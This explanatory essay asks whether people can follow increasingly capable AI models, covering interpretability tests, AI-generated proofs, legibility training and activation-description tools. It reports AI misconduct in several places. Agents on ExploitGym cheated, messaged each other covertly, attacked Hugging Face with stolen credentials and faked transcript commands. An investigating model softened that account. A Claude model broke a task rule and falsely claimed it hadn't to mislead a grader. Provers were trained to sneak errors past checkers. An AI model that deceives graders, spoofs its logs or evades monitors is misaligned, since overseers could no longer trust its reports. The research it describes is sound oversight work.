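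The experiment tested 767 randomly chosen units. A unit is a neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each unit, people saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two more pictures and had to choose the one that activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

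People scored about 80% on all nine models. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. In another version, the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit. People did worse with these, and their scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose. The synthetic method may have favored GoogLeNet because earlier researchers had developed it mainly on that model, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each model.

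Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because they were choosing between the most extreme pictures available. When the test was repeated on two models with slightly less extreme pictures, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. People could recognise the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, but they had little idea how it responded to others.

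So the test found no sign of the rise that Olah expected, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. The researchers didn't test AlexNet, so their comparison starts with GoogLeNet, which is already the better model in Olah's example. As with the falling scores for single neurons in language models, a test of single units also can't rule out that larger models have crisper concepts spread over more units.

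The averages also hide an effect of scale. In the two models trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to read than earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in models of the same design trained on less data. Extra data may have made some layers easier to read and others harder.

Tests like this are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing GPT-2's 307,200 neurons would cost over $1 million, so it's not surprising that researchers mostly use AI judges for language models.

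### Models that decide as people do

A model might also resemble people in the decisions it makes. One measure of this, error consistency, compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong about a picture with how often that would happen by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. Matching on more than 68% suggests that they find the same pictures hard.

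Zimmermann and colleagues found that models whose decisions were more like people's had units that were no easier to read, and the same was true of more accurate models. They had a reason to expect otherwise. Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2021 that models trained on larger datasets made decisions more like people's, so those models might have been relying on the same features of a picture as people do. But a model can agree with a person about which pictures show a dog without having a unit that the person would recognise as a dog detector.

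### Do all strong models end up with the same concepts?

Stronger models may also use familiar concepts for a more general reason. Researchers can use a network's activations to measure how far apart it places any two pictures or sentences. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these distances become more similar across vision and language models as the models get larger. They suggest that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. People learn from the same reality, so their concepts may be close to the ones models are approaching.

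A common measure of agreement uses nearest neighbours. For each of *n* items, take the *k* items that model A places closest to it, *Aᵢ*, and the *k* that model B places closest, *Bᵢ*. Then

agreement = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*

If the three items nearest to "cello" are violin, guitar and orchestra in A, and violin, guitar and bow in B, then A and B share two of the three. The score for "cello" is therefore 2/3. Global measures instead compare the whole arrangement of items at once.

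Gröger and colleagues objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models can get higher scores by chance. One reason is that researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match that arises by chance will usually be higher for the larger models.

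They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that A's "cello" might line up with B's "bicycle", and measuring how high the scores still were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction largely removed the upward trend in the global measures, but the trend in nearest neighbours remained. As models get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are.

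Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can itself remove a global trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models.

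For human readers, the more important problem is that agreement between two models doesn't show that people can understand the shared concept. Developers train models on much of the same data with similar methods, so the models could all learn the same unfamiliar concept. If every strong chess program favoured the same odd pawn move, a player would still have to work out why.

### Teaching grandmasters

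Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people don't have, because programs have played it better than people for decades. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself, so it couldn't have copied ideas from human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found in 2022 that its network encoded concepts that people use. But they mostly looked for concepts that people already had, so their study couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge was new.

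Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the rest:

1. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activity that stood for a plan over several moves. Among the directions *v* that met the requirements for a concept, they chose the one with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of its components. This favours directions that involve few neurons.
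2. They kept directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
3. They used example positions to teach each concept to another AI that didn't have it, and kept the concepts that helped.
4. They turned the best examples into puzzles for four top grandmasters.

The grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

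| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". When tested on the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions before the lesson and in two of four after it.

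These gains are encouraging but weak evidence. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players might also have learned only to pick moves that look unnatural. But they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

The third step matters more for Olah's conjecture. Schut and colleagues threw out concepts that another AI couldn't learn from examples, and these presumably included many of the ones people would find hardest. The study therefore shows that people, or at least some of the best players in the world, can learn some superhuman concepts, but it doesn't show what share they can learn.

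The concepts that people did understand were made of familiar chess ideas, often combined in ways that broke the usual principles. The concept behind the bishop puzzle, for example, was closely related to the ordinary idea of gaining space. If other subjects are like chess, models that are somewhat better than people may be hard to follow mainly because they combine known ideas in unusual ways.

### Proofs that experts struggle to read

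Mathematics is now a second test case. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation will do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, tried to read the paper that night. In messages that appear in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the paper seemed like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", called its central construction "alien craziness", and said that nobody could read it without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant. She had to ask Astra for a clear statement of what one part achieved, and Astra pieced it together from all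 over the paper.

The first of these two separate complaints is about the writing, which is relatively easy to fix. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most or all of the papers were hard to read even for experts, but that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

The second complaint is about the idea itself, which a better write-up can't make familiar. But the new idea is only part of the proof. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof introduces a new way to encode values and a kind of random noise that rarely changes an honest encoding. It then applies an existing theorem by human mathematicians unchanged. As with AlphaZero's plans, the strange part connects to something experts already know.

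Experts have absorbed some AI results quickly. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that the mathematician Will Sawin spent a weekend on the proof and then decided to write up an improvement. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a November refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who call it "elementary".

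In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes having an AI proof of a problem that had been open for years. The researcher believed the proof was correct but decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch than to work out the AI's argument. Human proofs can be hard to understand too. In 2020, Quanta Magazine's *Graced With Knowledge, Mathematicians Seek to Understand* described mathematicians struggling with a proof by computer scientists, and compared the situation to getting correct answers from aliens.

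### Checked but not understood

The most extreme case came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and has no readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as betting that most of it is unnecessary. If he is right, the proof is unreadable partly because it is padded.

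The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were (Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Euler proof, about fluids without friction, was readable. The Navier-Stokes proof, about ordinary fluids, had a broadly clear strategy but needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was the least digested, although at first glance it seemed to use the full power of modern number theory rather than an unknown kind of mathematics.

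Alpöge worked on all three and used AI heavily, so the difference probably comes largely from how much people had rewritten. In September, Tao had noted that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments for an earlier result about fluids. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by phone.

People established that the Riemann proof was correct within a day of its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. People can run all four without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

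Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to work it out again from the idea. If someone says that 131 × 137 is four million, Buzzard knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. A calculator would show that the answer is wrong, but not why.

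Mathematicians disagree about how much a check is worth without that understanding. Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). DeMillo and Lipton go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), arguing that a proof becomes knowledge only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of dense manuscripts use up the attention needed to do this.

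A readable proof can mislead people even when it comes with a successful formal check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can be correct while someone who studies the written proof learns a different argument. Similarly, a chain of thought can be clear without showing how the model got its answer.

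Checking work without understanding it also requires an exact statement of what to check. The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement that experts had already vetted. Nobody has written one for "the agent did what the user wanted", so a supervisor who can't follow an agent's ideas has no equivalent of Lean for checking its work.

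## Can better readers keep up with stronger models?

Better readers are helping people keep up with stronger models, but many of those readers are AI systems whose work people can't fully check. In August 2026, investigators with about 1,300 long records of agents' reasoning to review gave most of the reading to an AI model, which made mistakes. Developers can also train a strong model to write text that weaker readers can check, and new tools describe a network's internal activity in plain English. There is little evidence yet on whether either approach will keep up as models improve.

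### 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

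The written reasoning revealed the agents' motive. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read transcripts of their actions, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Someone who saw only the attack would probably have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

The reasoning also helped expose false records. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contain such fakes, all apparently small tests. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then notes in its reasoning that the fake worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned not to worry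 about anyone scoring it, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, that policy helped expose the fakes.

But there was far too much text for people to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and over 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

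Reading short extracts didn't solve the problem, because the extracts made little sense without the surrounding text. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Few studies have measured how well people follow model reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues mention one from 2025, in which Bhambri and colleagues asked people whether reasoning traces were interpretable. Roytburg and colleagues also cite older research showing that wordy text increases readers' mental load. This complicates their results, since some of the traces that helped small models most were long and repetitive. A small model can read thousands of words in seconds, so a trace that suits it may be too long for a person.

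### Training a model to convince a weak checker

Another approach is to make the text easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a school maths problem was correct.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from earlier in training. The comparison used the same model before and after the extra training, so the extra training caused the change.

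The researchers then added a second, much weaker model as a checker. They call the strong model the prover and the weak one the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The verifier practised on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
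2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
3. The prover's new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that the same tricks would no longer work.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward was

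- *V′*, if *V′* was above zero and the solution fitted the role
- −*V′*, if *V′* was above zero and the solution didn't fit the role
- −1, if *V′* was zero or below

A sneaky prover earned 0.5 for a wrong solution that scored 0.5 above average, but −0.5 for a correct solution with the same score. In either role, the prover earned −1 for an unconvincing solution, which pushed it to be convincing above all.

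The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3 and concluded that the father is 75. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake because each multiplication was correct.

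By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could before it. The prover had also become more accurate, but only by about half as much as when it was rewarded only for correct answers. This lost accuracy is called a legibility tax. Sneaky solutions became harder for both people and the verifier to catch, which suggests that a small model can stand in for a hurried person. The evidence for this last result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

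The results depended on the size of the gap between prover and verifier. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these two cases, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If they are right, this method could stop working once the gap in ability between models and their readers grows too large.

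Separating solving from explaining may avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training a second model to translate a finished solution into a form that is easier to check. The model that solves the problem stays the same, so this training puts no pressure on its original reasoning. The solutions became clearer with no loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people for future work.

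Both methods help a reader check whether a solution is correct, but when an agent attacks another company, a supervisor also needs to know why it did so. Kirchner and colleagues' training method requires problems with known answers, and they tried it only on school maths.

### Asking questions about a network's activity

Researchers are also building tools that describe a model's activations in words, which could reveal reasoning the model never wrote down. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these tools produce sentences, so nobody has to label features.

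Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activity. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers record activations while the original model processes a text, then add them to the oracle's own activity at a few placeholder tokens. A question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" follows. The addition is

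*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *v* is the recorded one. The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, so that neither swamps the other.

The oracles learned from about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

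The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. The improvement was smaller on a task with hidden instructions, at 59% compared with 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, methods that only prompted the model and read its replies did better than the oracle.

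Knowing when to believe an activation oracle is hard. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that their stated confidence gave no useful information. Asking for the answer twenty times and measuring how often the replies agreed was a better guide.

### Describing the activity and rebuilding it

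An oracle can also make up an answer from cues in the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using an oracle they had trained themselves. When they asked it about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

Their main method asks no question. One model turns an activation into a short description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. The measure of success is

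share explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activation has an error of 0.15, the share explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 70%. The finished systems reached 60% to 80%.

The reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code, like the agents in the translation game. In early runs without the practice on summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. In the final systems, rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

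To test whether a description reflected something the model was using, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's activity. The change worked about half the time, and the new line most often ended in "mouse" or "house".

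The descriptions can reveal things that the text leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the script claiming that it hadn't. The model wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. They showed signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about it.

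### Do the descriptions get better with stronger models?

The describing model starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a stronger model automatically gets a stronger reader. It isn't clear whether this is enough for readers to keep up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their system for three Claude models. The version for Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three, explained the smallest share of the model's activity but gave the most informative descriptions on four of five tests. They warn against treating this as a comparison of model sizes, since the amount of training also differed.

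In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It generally guessed better from descriptions of its own internal activity than from the text, so the descriptions must have contained knowledge that it had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for such descriptions to uncover. That result is encouraging for knowledge that a model can't put into words, but it isn't evidence about knowledge that a strong model chooses to withhold.

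More training doesn't reliably make the tool more useful. In one test, Qwen had to answer maths problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the tool's description mentioned a plausible method. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstruction kept improving. The details that help to rebuild an activation are not always the ones a supervisor needs. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study that found several such tools no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

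These tools also add to the amount people have to read. A description of one token can be nearly 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a million-token transcript could add almost 500 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over up to 256 tokens and describing the average. Averaging over a moderate stretch helped reveal made-up facts, because signs of them were spread across a passage. But it hid secret words, which showed up mainly at one point.

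### When the explainer is wrong

AI readers do improve, and OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better. But a clear explanation can still be wrong, and the descriptions of Claude's activity often contained false statements about the text the model was reading. When Claude read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by rewarding true ones at the end of training, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

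A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model was thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an explanation may come from the describing model's own processing rather than from the activity it is reading. If the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes, it also shares that model's assumptions, so it could guess a plausible explanation.

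The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with Sol. It missed a lot of the data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because the other agents had approved it.

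Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But the investigation would have been impossible to complete in six days without AI.

The investigators could look up the passages that Sol cited, but finding what Sol had missed was much harder. Sol's search for faked commands turned up the 96 transcripts but missed several others, including the one from the agent that had started the message board.
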